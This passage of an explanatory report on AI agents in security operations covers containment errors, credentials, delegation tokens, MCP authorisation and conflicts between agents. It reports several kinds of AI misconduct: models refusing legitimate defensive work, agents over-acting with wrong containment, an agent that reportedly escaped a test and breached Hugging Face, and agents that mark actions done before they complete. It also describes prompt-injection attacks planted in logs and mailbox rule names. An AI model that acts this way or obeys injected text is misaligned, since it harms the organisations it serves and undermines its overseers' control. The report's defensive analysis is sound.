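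These times assume that someone is available to reverse the action. At 02:30, the on-call analyst can re-enable an account in a minute if they know about the mistake, but the clerk may have no working mail account to report it from.

### What two products allow by default

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of the Defender security suite, has no containment tools in its documented permissions. It can read security data and, for email alerts, the messages themselves. Its only permission to change anything is "Alerts (manage)". The agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. It resolves the alert if it judges it to be a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the attack to be real.

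By default, this agent can finish a case alone only by closing it. Microsoft has extended the agent, in preview, to a few identity alerts, including one for a "Possible BEC-related inbox rule". BEC is business email compromise, a fraud that often uses a stolen mailbox, so this alert closely resembles the payroll case. A mistaken "false alarm" verdict would close the alert and leave the forwarding rule active. Analysts can inspect the agent's steps and change its verdict if someone reopens the closed case. Microsoft claims that triage was measurably more accurate and efficient in controlled evaluations.

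The tasks Microsoft describes for its other Defender agents also do not include containment. According to Microsoft, the Threat Hunting Agent turns an analyst's questions into log queries, and the Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent writes reports on a schedule. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent continuously looks for attacks that existing rules missed and raises new alerts with recommended fixes.

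Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running code, has more general powers, and some defenders use it for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) urges those customers to switch from "full-access" to "auto-review" mode. Auto-review assesses any action that needs elevated permissions before Codex carries it out, and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. Full-access mode lacks this check. OpenAI also recommends permission profiles that restrict which systems the agent can reach.

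### Tests of agents that can contain an attack

When agents have containment tools, they often use them on the wrong targets. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models in a simulator where an attack continues while the agent investigates. The attacker is also a language model, limited to a set of permitted moves. It sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The defending agent has 15 steps in which to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset users or submit a report. The simulator scores containment only on the actions the agent took, not on what it reported.

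Each model played 40 episodes:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

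All four models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often also contained something harmless. Barnes concludes that the models lack restraint, and rates Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longest and took a wrong action in the smallest share of episodes.

Sonnet 4.5 looks less careful without the episodes in which it contained nothing. It contained something in 25 episodes and made a wrong containment in 18 of them, or 72%. The same calculation gives 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Much of Sonnet's advantage came from acting less often. In its other 15 episodes nobody contained the attacker, and the scoring does not penalise that.

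These rates probably don't apply to a working SOC. The models' instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged them to act, and no person or rule could block a request before it ran. Barnes also noticed during development that models contained less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin. The study has no human baseline, all four models have newer successors, and the paper counts 20 standard-difficulty scenarios in its evaluation set but reports results on 40. Still, every model made wrong containments in a large share of its episodes, which is a good reason to test an agent's actions separately from its verdicts.

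Barnes trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct containment and penalties for wrong containment, but the model still took a wrong containment action in 70% of episodes.

Agents can also do too little. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how agents respond after a break-in, with 280 checkpoints from investigation to repair. The agents it tested found the problems that alerts pointed to, but struggled to search the disk for others and to complete the repairs. In the payroll case, an agent like this might revoke the sessions but leave the forwarding rule in place.

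### How a valid call goes wrong

An agent can write a call correctly and still name the wrong machine. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated SOC in which an analyst agent traced an attack to the machine vpn-gw-2, but the agent standing in as team lead had contained vpn-gw-1. The analyst agent objected and cited its evidence, but the lead refused to change the target. The final record still listed vpn-gw-1 as contained, although the analyst agent's written account named vpn-gw-2.

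A format check would not have caught this error, because both names were plausible targets. Software could instead compare the target with the machine named in the case evidence and hold the call when they differ.

Attackers can also try to choose the target. Barnes planted instructions in the logs and emails and counted a violation whenever an agent used a name, such as a domain, that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious commands to ignore previous instructions rarely worked, but instructions that fitted the incident produced violation rates of 15% to 25%, depending on the model. An attacker could use such text to make the SOC's agent disconnect a server the business needs.

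Stale data can lead to the same kind of mistake. Company networks reassign addresses, so an address in an hour-old log may now belong to a colleague's laptop. Immediately before it acts, the agent needs to check which machine holds the address and identify that machine by a permanent identifier. In the payroll case, if the copy of the leave calendar dates from the previous morning and the clerk's manager approved a holiday that afternoon, the lookup will succeed but return an outdated "no leave".

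A product may also report success before it has completed an action. If the clerk's laptop is asleep, the EDR service can accept an isolation command but cannot apply it until the laptop wakes. If the agent then writes "laptop isolated" in the case record, the analyst may move on while the laptop is not yet isolated. It is safer for the agent to record the isolation as requested, check the laptop's state, and mark it as isolated only when the EDR confirms it.

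Sometimes no reply arrives, and the agent cannot tell whether the command failed or the reply was lost. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) advises developers to make errors in their own software distinguishable from errors sent by the other side. This matters because the identity system may have carried out the command even if the connector timed out. Repeating a session revocation is usually harmless, though it would log the user out again if she had just signed in with a new password. Repeating a password reset can cancel the password that the analyst has just read to her over the phone. Before retrying, the agent should check the account's current state, or it should send the same unique identifier with each attempt so that the product can ignore duplicates.

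### When the model refuses the work

An investigation can also stop because the model refuses to do the next step, or because the provider's safety software blocks the request. Defenders need to examine malicious programs, stolen credentials and attack commands, and asking a model to help can trigger refusals like GPT-5's in SIABench.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests, a figure that includes vague answers that withheld useful detail. The refusal rate was zero for log analysis, 18.9% for incident response, 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them).

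The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement that the work was authorised and 11.6% of those without one. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from refused requests, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because repeating an unchanged request sometimes succeeds. Even so, SOC agents may face the same problem, because their standing instructions commonly state that they have permission to investigate.

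The exact rates are out of date, but the problem continued with newer models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

Researchers disagree about how a model should separate defenders from attackers. Campbell and colleagues want models to take intent and authorisation into account. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) would instead judge a request by its technical content. They weigh how much it would contribute to an attack, the risk, the technical complexity, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Under their approach, an attacker gains nothing by typing "I am authorised". But an incident responder and an intruder may need the same explanation of a malicious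 program, in which case a provider can tell them apart only by checking who the customer is.

### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

Refusals affected a real investigation in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separated security signals from routine events, and the links between those signals revealed the break-in. Responders then used analysis agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

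Hugging Face's responders first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs in-house. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face credits open models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the attacker's encrypted code.

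Hugging Face does not say that AI carried out any of the containment, which included rebuilding machines, revoking credentials and closing the vulnerability. It thanks the teams who responded around the clock. The incident is therefore evidence that AI can help with detection and log analysis, but little evidence of how safely agents contain attacks.

Detection also did not stop the attack quickly. The recorded actions run from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

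### Trusted access for defenders

Model providers now offer programmes that relax safeguards for customers whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a Defense Access tier for security operations, incident response and malware analysis. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to triage alerts without joining, but the company has warned that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. It also cautions that approved users may still meet refusals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. If an organisation first applies during an attack, the intruder could easily achieve their goal before it gets a decision.

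OpenAI's equivalent for most defenders is Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, even after approval, an administrator has to enable the relaxed safeguards, and on some products the user must also turn them on for the request. Some of OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation also has the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

Relaxing the safeguards around a model doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as developing exploits and bypassing authentication, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue's relaxed safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The requests mostly involved attackers' techniques, so the test doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps with ordinary SOC work.

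The programmes fit less well when a SOC buys its agent or hires a contractor. Daybreak covers only internal work, and OpenAI directs companies that serve customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for a managed service, in which a contractor's staff use the model and deliver finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model directly, such as an assistant that analysts can question freely, are not yet eligible.

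A SOC also has to decide which systems a less restricted model can reach. OpenAI advises customers to run Daybreak security work in controlled environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. A response agent cannot fully follow that advice, because it needs access to the live identity system to revoke a session. The SOC can separate malware analysis from response. In the payroll case, one model could examine the suspected password-stealing program in a sealed environment and list the addresses the program contacts, while the response agent keeps its narrow set of containment tools and never handles the program.

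## Whose credentials an agent uses

A tool list limits what a model can request, but the identity system and the EDR don't receive that list. They carry out any command that the attached credential, such as a password, key or token, permits. An attacker who steals the credential can send commands directly and bypass every check in the agent's software. The SOC can lend the agent an analyst's login, share one account among several agents, or give each agent its own identity, and this choice sets an upper limit on the damage.

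### Borrowing the analyst's login

The quickest way to connect an agent is to run it under an analyst's account. The agent then has all of the analyst's access, including parts that no investigation needs. In the payroll case, the on-call analyst can disable accounts, isolate machines and open the team's notes on earlier incidents. A triage agent under the same login can do all of this, although it needs only sign-in logs and a leave calendar. Its actions would also be recorded as the analyst's.

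A thief who steals the login gets the same access. A second check may stop a thief who has only the password, but not one who steals a session that has already passed the check. The thief can also approve containment if the response agent waits for the analyst's approval and giving it requires only the analyst's login.

If an agent uses an analyst's credentials, the SOC can withdraw its access only by ending the analyst's sessions and changing the password, which interrupts the analyst in the middle of an incident. The agent also stops working when the analyst leaves the company, so a team may be tempted to keep a former employee's account active.

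### One service account for several agents

A service account is a login that belongs to software rather than a person. It keeps agents out of staff accounts, but if several agents share one, its permissions have to cover everything that any of them does. A shared account in the payroll SOC would need to read logs for the triage agent, open the clerk's mailbox for the investigation agent, and disable accounts for the response agent. The triage agent's credential could then be used to disable accounts, even though the agent has no tool for doing so on its list.

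Shared accounts often rely on a static key, a secret string that works until someone replaces it. Each agent's software needs a copy, so a thief can take the key from whichever agent's software the SOC protects least. If the SOC replaces the key every 30 days, a thief who copies it on a random day can use it for another 15 days on average, unless someone notices.

Disabling the account stops all three agents, and replacing the key means updating all three. If the SOC suspects only the triage agent, it has to choose between leaving a possibly stolen key active and losing its automated investigations during an attack.

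### A separate identity for each agent

In the third arrangement, each agent has its own account, with permissions for its own task. The agent proves its identity to an authorisation server, which issues a token that works for one product, permits a few actions and expires after perhaps five minutes. A thief who copies the triage agent's token can read sign-in logs until the token expires, but cannot disable user accounts.

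A short lifetime protects less well against a stolen containment token, because a program can disable hundreds of accounts in five minutes. The identity system itself therefore has to enforce the hourly limit on containment. The agent also needs a long-lived secret, often a private key, to prove its identity. A thief who copies that key can request new tokens until the SOC disables the agent's identity, so the SOC should store the key where software can use it but not export it.

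Access is simplest to withdraw when each agent has its own identity. The SOC disables that identity, the authorisation server stops issuing it tokens, and the other agents continue working. Tokens already issued may work until they expire, unless the product checks with the authorisation server on every call.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The models' own restraint did not prevent the breaches, so a SOC should limit its agents through credentials and the systems that check them.

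### How a delegated token records who acts for whom

Delegation means that one person or agent gives another the authority to act on its behalf. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for issuing tokens, has a procedure for this called token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An impersonation token identifies only the analyst, so the product that receives it cannot tell that an agent is using it. A delegation token identifies both the analyst and the agent.

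Suppose that at 02:25 the analyst has failed to reach the clerk and asks the investigation agent to get the account disabled. That agent holds a token to act for the analyst, and passes the request and a token on to the response agent. The exchange then works like this:

1. The response agent's software sends two tokens to the authorisation server. The subject token, which came with the request, represents the analyst and names the investigation agent as the one acting for them. The actor token represents the response agent.
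2. The software also names the product where it will use the new token, here the identity system, and the permission it wants.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and decides whether the response agent may act for this analyst. The subject token can include an entry that lists who may do so.
4. If the SOC's policy allows the exchange, the server issues a new token.
5. The response agent sends that token to the identity system with its command. The identity system checks the token and disables the account.

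The new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "analyst-03",
  "act": {
    "sub": "response-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "investigation-agent"}
  },
  "aud": "identity-system",
  "scope": "accounts:disable",
  "exp": 1791340200
}
```

The first `sub` is the person whose authority the agent uses. The outer `act` is the current actor and the inner one is the previous actor, so the nesting records the chain of delegation. `aud` is the product that should accept the token, `scope` is the permission, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, which is 02:30 in this example.

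This token would also let the agent disable the finance director's account, because its scope covers disabling any account. The standard lets each product define what its scopes mean, so a SOC can limit a token to the clerk's account only if the identity system supports such a narrow permission. If the agent's request lists reading and disabling rights and names both the identity system and the mail system, it asks for both rights at each system.

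The chain is also mainly a record. Jones and colleagues require the receiving product to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The identity system therefore cannot refuse a request on the grounds that the chain shows the investigation agent started it. The authorisation server can refuse at step 3, when the investigation agent is still the current actor in the subject token.

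Revoking the original token does not automatically revoke the new one either. If the SOC revokes the analyst's token at 02:26, the new token still works until 02:30, unless the SOC has built a way to pass the revocation on. The new token also need not name the agent. If the software sends only the subject token, the result can only be impersonation. If it also sends an actor token for the agent, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

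At 02:15 the triage agent started by itself while the analyst was asleep. Nobody had delegated anything to it, so it acted on its own behalf, with its own permissions. Token exchange can tie an agent's access to the person who requested an action, but when containment starts automatically, the agent's access depends entirely on how narrowly the SOC has set the agent's own permissions.

Products also record delegation in different ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards lack a consistent format for recording it across common token types, and proposes one. The proposal is an individual's draft from April 2026 that no standards body has adopted. Until products share a format, a SOC that combines several vendors' tools may lose the record of delegation when one product hands over to the next.

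### What the current MCP specification requires

An agent may reach its tools through MCP without authorisation, because the July 2026 edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. Servers that agents reach over a network should follow the specification's rules if they support authorisation. Servers that run as local programs on the agent's machine should instead take credentials from their environment, which is the set of settings the machine passes to the program. In practice, these credentials can be a static key.

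The rules for network servers are stricter:

- The agent's software must name the MCP server it wants to use whenever it requests a token.
- The server must reject any token that the authorisation server did not issue for it.
- The server must not pass the agent's token on to the product behind it. If that product requires a token, the server has to obtain a separate one.
- The agent's software must not reuse its registration credentials with a different authorisation server, a rule that Model Context Protocol clarified in this edition.

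Together, these rules mean that a token stolen from the leave-calendar server won't work at the EDR server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived tokens, because requests made with a stolen token look legitimate. It notes that binding a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it.

Because an MCP server is not allowed to pass on the token it receives, it sends the EDR product its own credential. That credential may permit isolating every computer in the company, and it does not identify the agent that made the request. The MCP server therefore has to check the agent's permissions itself before it sends the command. It could use token exchange (RFC 8693) to pass the agent's identity to the EDR product, but the core specification does not list that standard, so a SOC cannot assume that an MCP product supports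 it.

Agents can also request more access while they work. If a token lacks a permission, the server should return an error that names the missing one, and the agent's software can request a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol, the software should request the new permission together with all those it requested before, so that earlier work doesn't fail. A triage agent that obtained mailbox access for one alert could therefore keep it for the next. A SOC can prevent this by having the authorisation server refuse certain permissions to the triage agent, and by starting each case with a new token with minimal permissions.

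### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to steal a credential if an agent will use its own on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to use its access for a person who lacks that access.

Suppose the payroll SOC's night contractor can read alerts but not employees' mail. The contractor asks the investigation agent to summarise the clerk's recent messages about salaries "for case 0214". The agent opens the mailbox with its own login, which has permission, so the mail system returns the messages. Every technical check succeeds, but none covers the contractor's own permissions, so the contractor reads salary data that they could not have opened themselves.

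A delegated token can prevent this by naming the contractor as the subject and the agent as the actor. The mail system can then refuse the request because the contractor has no right to read the mailbox. It should require both the contractor and the agent to have permission, because otherwise a contractor with broad rights could use the agent to go beyond the agent's limits.

The same token gives little protection against the hidden message described earlier, which leads the agent to send salary data out through an address lookup. If the on-call analyst asks the agent to examine the mailbox, the token correctly identifies the analyst, who is allowed to read the mail, so the mail system returns it. The SOC therefore has to limit what the agent can do with the data after reading it, for example by denying the agent tools that send text outside the organisation.

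The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a related case. An organisation gives its software-update agent broad permission to change files. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the IT group that may delete logs. In a SOC, this would destroy the evidence that the investigation agent needs.

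MCP servers can also become confused deputies. Some connect many agents to an outside service using one fixed identity. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, an attacker with a stolen authorisation code, a short-lived code that software exchanges for a token, can gain access through such a server without the user's consent. The specification therefore requires these servers to ask for the user's consent separately for each piece of agent software that registers with them automatically.

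### How far the read-only triage agent reaches

A list of an agent's permissions can understate what it can cause to happen. Its effective reach is its own permissions plus those of every agent that carries out its requests unchecked:

reach(A) = permissions(A) ∪ reach(B₁) ∪ reach(B₂) ∪ …

where each B is an agent that acts on A's requests without an independent check. The formula uses B's reach because B may have unchecked helpers of its own.

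In the payroll case, the triage agent can read sign-in logs and the leave calendar, write to the case record, and close or escalate alerts. It has no permission to change accounts. But if the response agent acts whenever the case record contains a line such as "confirmed compromise, disable this account", the triage agent can disable accounts by writing that line. Giving the agents separate credentials does not prevent this, because the response agent uses its own valid credential.

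The chain can begin outside the company. The thief names the new forwarding rule, and the mail log records the name. If the name contains text that persuades the triage agent to report the finance director's account as compromised, that report could go into the case record and lead the response agent to lock the director out. The law firm Reed Smith describes the same mechanism in its summary of the six-agency guidance, where a compromised agent with few permissions affects one with more because the second uses the first one's output as input.

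How much the triage agent can affect depends on what ordinary software checks before the response agent's command runs. Suppose the company has 3,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to administrators, directors and essential software.

| Check before an account is disabled | Accounts the triage agent could get disabled |
|---|---|
| None | 3,000 |
| Software refuses the 200 protected accounts | 2,800 |
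| Software accepts only an account named in the SIEM alert that opened the case | 1 |
| The analyst must approve the action | None without approval |

The third check takes little effort and does the most to limit what an action can reach when it doesn't wait for a person. But it depends on the alert, and attackers can sometimes trigger alerts about an account they choose. This is difficult with the payroll rule, which requires a successful sign-in followed by a new forwarding rule. It would be easy with a rule that raises an alert after ten failed sign-ins, since anyone can enter a wrong password. Containment should therefore be available only for alerts that are hard to trigger on someone else's account.

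The check must also take the account name directly from the SIEM. If it compares the request with the case record instead, a triage agent that can edit the record can make the two match.

An agent's reach also includes what it can read. The triage agent cannot open the clerk's mailbox, but the investigation agent can, and the two share the case record. If the investigation agent copies whole messages into the record, everyone with access to the case can read them, including the outside contractor. It could instead record the message identifiers and a short finding, and leave the messages in the mail system, where the normal permissions apply.

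### How often agents share accounts and keys

The most detailed figures come from Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Respondents could choose several ways in which their organisations represent an agent's identity:

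| Identity an agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program) | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

An agent with its own identity may not have its own permissions. When Baron asked how organisations typically determine an agent's access, only 18% said it depends on the agent's own permissions. Another 23% said it follows the permissions of the person making the request. This can be sensible delegation if the token also names the agent; otherwise, the agent is borrowing the person's credentials.

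Many organisations also leave credentials in use for a long time, or do not know how long. A fifth replace them continuously or at each use, 17% daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. Another 33% are unsure how often they replace them.

A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance with the identity vendor Strata, found that 44% of organisations use or plan to use static keys for agents, and 43% use or plan to use usernames and passwords. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) gives the sample as more than 285 IT and security professionals. Strata also reports 35% for shared service accounts, but it omits "or plan to use" when reporting the other two figures, so all three may overstate current use.

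Both sponsors sell products that address the problem, and neither survey is specific to SOCs. In Baron's survey, half the organisations use security or monitoring agents, but 18% use no agents, so some answers may describe expectations. Sharing was still common in both surveys, at 43% and 35%, and a SOC should check whether its agents have separate accounts before assuming that they do.

An organisation needs to know which agents exist before it can withdraw their access. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that, in the Strata survey, 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of their agents and 32% keep records that are not real-time. Baron found that 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. To cut off access, 49% disable the agent's identity, 49% revoke its active tokens and 42% shut down the machine or environment where it runs. Shutting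 down the environment stops the agent but does not disable a key that a thief has already copied.

### What the six agencies and NIST recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the separate-identity arrangement. They also recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that a trusted register link each identity to its approved role. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the register. Credentials that expire when the job is complete should replace static secrets.

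The agencies also want the agent to prove its identity again before every privileged call, and a central policy service to decide on that particular request. This protects against outdated decisions. For example, the policy service might approve the response agent's access at 02:18, and at 02:24 the analyst might reach the clerk, who confirms the sign-in from a hotel. An agent that relies on the earlier approval can still disable the account at 02:25. A fresh check would stop it, provided the policy service also reads the analyst's update to the case.

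For systems with several agents, the guidance suggests separate roles called Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In the payroll SOC, the triage and investigation agents would be Readers and the response agent would be the Actuator. An Orchestrator would assign the work but have no mailbox access or containment permissions. This division limits what a stolen credential exposes, but if the Actuator follows the Orchestrator's instructions without any check, the Orchestrator can effectively do everything the Actuator can. The guidance therefore calls for strict controls where one agent hands work to another, and for delegations that expire.

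It would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. This rule needs special care with a response agent, because its job involves changing accounts. The identity system should prevent the agent from modifying its own account or those of other agents, and the agent's permission should let it disable accounts but not grant roles.

The guidance supports these recommendations with illustrative scenarios. It gives no measurements of how much each control reduces harm, though most of the controls apply long-established security practice to a new kind of software.

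In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to put such controls into practice. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to test existing identity standards on agents. One of the project's three possible use cases is agents that analyse security information and recommend or take action. Booth and colleagues consider the risk of these agents elevated because security data is sensitive.

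The paper poses more questions than it answers, including how to set least privilege (the minimum access that a task needs) for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The investigation agent, for example, may need the mail system for one alert and a payroll database for the next. Granting it all the access it might need in advance makes it a valuable target, but granting access case by case slows it down.

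*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk due in November, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example set-ups built from commercial products, which would help SOCs more than another list of principles.

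### Costs and gaps in product support

Setting up credentials takes days of engineering work for many agents. In Baron's survey, 17% of respondents said that implementing and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes less than a day, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days and 7% said more than ten. The remaining third were mostly unsure. Of those who gave an estimate, about 40% said four days or more. The question did not distinguish shared accounts from dedicated identities, so the extra time needed for a dedicated identity cannot be worked out from these figures.

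Fresh checks also make containment depend on the authorisation server and the policy service. If an attack or a fault takes either one down, the response agent cannot act. Letting the agent proceed without the check would give attackers a reason to disable these services, so it is safer for the agent to stop and for the analyst to have a separate, closely guarded emergency account.

MCP support varies between products, so buyers can learn little from the words "supports MCP" on a data sheet. An MCP product can omit authorisation, run locally with a static key, or follow all the rules for network servers and still not track which agent made a request. Buyers need to ask whether each agent can have its own credential, whether that credential expires, and whether the product can permit lookups without also permitting containment. A vendor can separate lookups from containment, as Microsoft does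 in the documented permissions for its Security Alert Triage Agent, which do not include containment.

Some older security products offer only a single key with administrator rights. A SOC can put a small gateway in front of such a product. The gateway keeps the key from the agents, gives each agent its own short-lived token, and accepts only the commands that the agent's role allows. Because the gateway holds the administrator key, the SOC has to protect the gateway as closely as the identity system.

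## Conflicts between agents and the record of who did what

Separate credentials limit what each agent can do, but two agents can still undo each other's work without exceeding their permissions. In the payroll case, three agents and the on-call analyst work on the same account at once. Each reads the account's state, takes seconds or minutes to decide, and then acts on information that may be out of date.

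### How agents and analysts collide

Suppose the response agent disables the clerk's account at 02:25, as the analyst requested. Four things could go wrong around that action.

**An agent and an analyst disable the same account.** The response agent disables the account for four hours. The analyst's screen doesn't show the change for a minute, so the analyst also disables the account by hand, with no end date. When the four hours end at 06:25, the agent's timer re-enables the account, which also removes the analyst's block. The SOC can prevent this by recording each block separately and restoring the account only after each party has lifted its own block.

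**One party restores access that another blocked.** The company's help desk has its own agent, which can unlock accounts. At 02:40 it receives a message, which may have come from the clerk or the thief, saying that the clerk cannot sign in. The help-desk agent finds the account disabled with no reason recorded and re-enables it.

**One agent closes an alert that another needs.** At 02:19 a second payroll account signs in from the same address, and the triage agent wrongly closes the alert as harmless. The investigation agent searches only open alerts for related activity, so it reports that the attack affects only one account.

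**An agent's searches trigger new alerts.** The investigation agent opens several mailboxes in a row, and a detection rule for unusual mailbox access raises an alert. If the triage agent escalates it, the investigation agent opens more mailboxes and sets off the rule again. The SOC could exempt the agent's account from the rule, but an attacker who stole the agent's credential could then read mail unnoticed. It is safer to suppress an alert only when the mailbox access matches a call in the agent software's log.

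Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace many failures of agent teams to problems that database engineers have studied for decades. In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since it was read. In a lost update, two agents edit the same text and the later save overwrites the earlier one. A correction can also arrive after an agent has started on the old plan. Language models make all of these problems more likely because they may run for minutes between reading and acting, while a tool call takes milliseconds.

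Agents that share a case record can overwrite each other's updates. According to *S-Bus* (2026), LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agent teams, have no rules about which agent owns a piece of shared text. A SOC can avoid overwritten notes by letting agents add entries but not edit them, as AIDA's ledger does.

### When both agents succeed and the result is wrong

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflict between two agents, neither of which made a mistake in its own reasoning. Both were working on a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs and manages software services. One had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. The other had to create a trial copy of one of those services for the next release.

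The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed. The other agent read the version number before the repair, so it built the copy from the faulty version. Both agents reported success. The repair agent's closing check listed the new copy, but the agent judged the copy outside its task. The fault would have stayed hidden until the next release sent live traffic to the copy. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would not have had the fault.

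Something similar could happen in the payroll case. An IT agent sets up a temporary mailbox for the locked-out clerk by copying the old mailbox's settings, including the thief's forwarding rule. The response agent then deletes the rule from the old mailbox. Both tasks succeed, but the new mailbox forwards payroll mail to the thief.

The error in the Kubernetes case came from what the agents read. They never changed the same object, so assigning each agent its own objects would not have prevented the error. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues chose because the agents' tasks conflicted, uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in 13% of trials. Ordinary SOC work has fewer conflicts, so its failure rate should be much lower.

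### Ownership, locks and expiring claims

A SOC can choose among several ways of making agents take turns, and each has its own weakness.

| Remedy | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Case ownership | One analyst or agent decides on the case, and the others only add notes | The owner goes off shift or crashes, or two cases with different owners concern one account |
| Lock | An agent reserves the account, and the others wait until it finishes | A slow agent holds up urgent containment |
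| Expiring claim | The reservation lapses after a set time | The first agent is still working when a second one starts |
| Check before acting | Agents work freely, but software rejects an action if the account has changed since the agent read it | The agent has to repeat its work, perhaps several times |
| Single actor | Only the response agent changes accounts, one request at a time | Containment stops if that agent fails, and it can still act on old information |

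Locks can also stop all work. If the response agent has reserved the clerk's account and is waiting for the laptop, while the investigation agent has reserved the laptop and is waiting for the account, neither can continue. Lyu and colleagues counted 0.81 such deadlocks per trial when agents used locks, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in turn. When software instead checked for conflicts at the end and made agents start again if it found any, they restarted 0.95 times per trial, were slower than agents working in turn, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

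When tasks conflict this much, a SOC loses almost nothing by running agents one after another. Running them in parallel is more useful when they work on unrelated cases.

Expiring claims avoid permanent deadlocks, but the time limit is hard to choose. CORTEX, the divided team described earlier, took a median of 152 seconds per alert, so a one-minute claim on the whole investigation would usually lapse too soon. Numbering the claims makes a lapse less dangerous. If the response agent's claim 41 lapses and the analyst then takes claim 42, the gateway in front of the identity system rejects any delayed command from the agent that carries number 41. This works only if every command passes through the gateway, including the analyst's.

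Lyu and colleagues propose notifying agents of changes instead of blocking the changes. Their software ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether to repair its own work. Without the ranking, agents could react to one another indefinitely. For example, a help-desk agent could keep re-enabling an account that a response agent keeps disabling. In a SOC, the analyst should rank highest.

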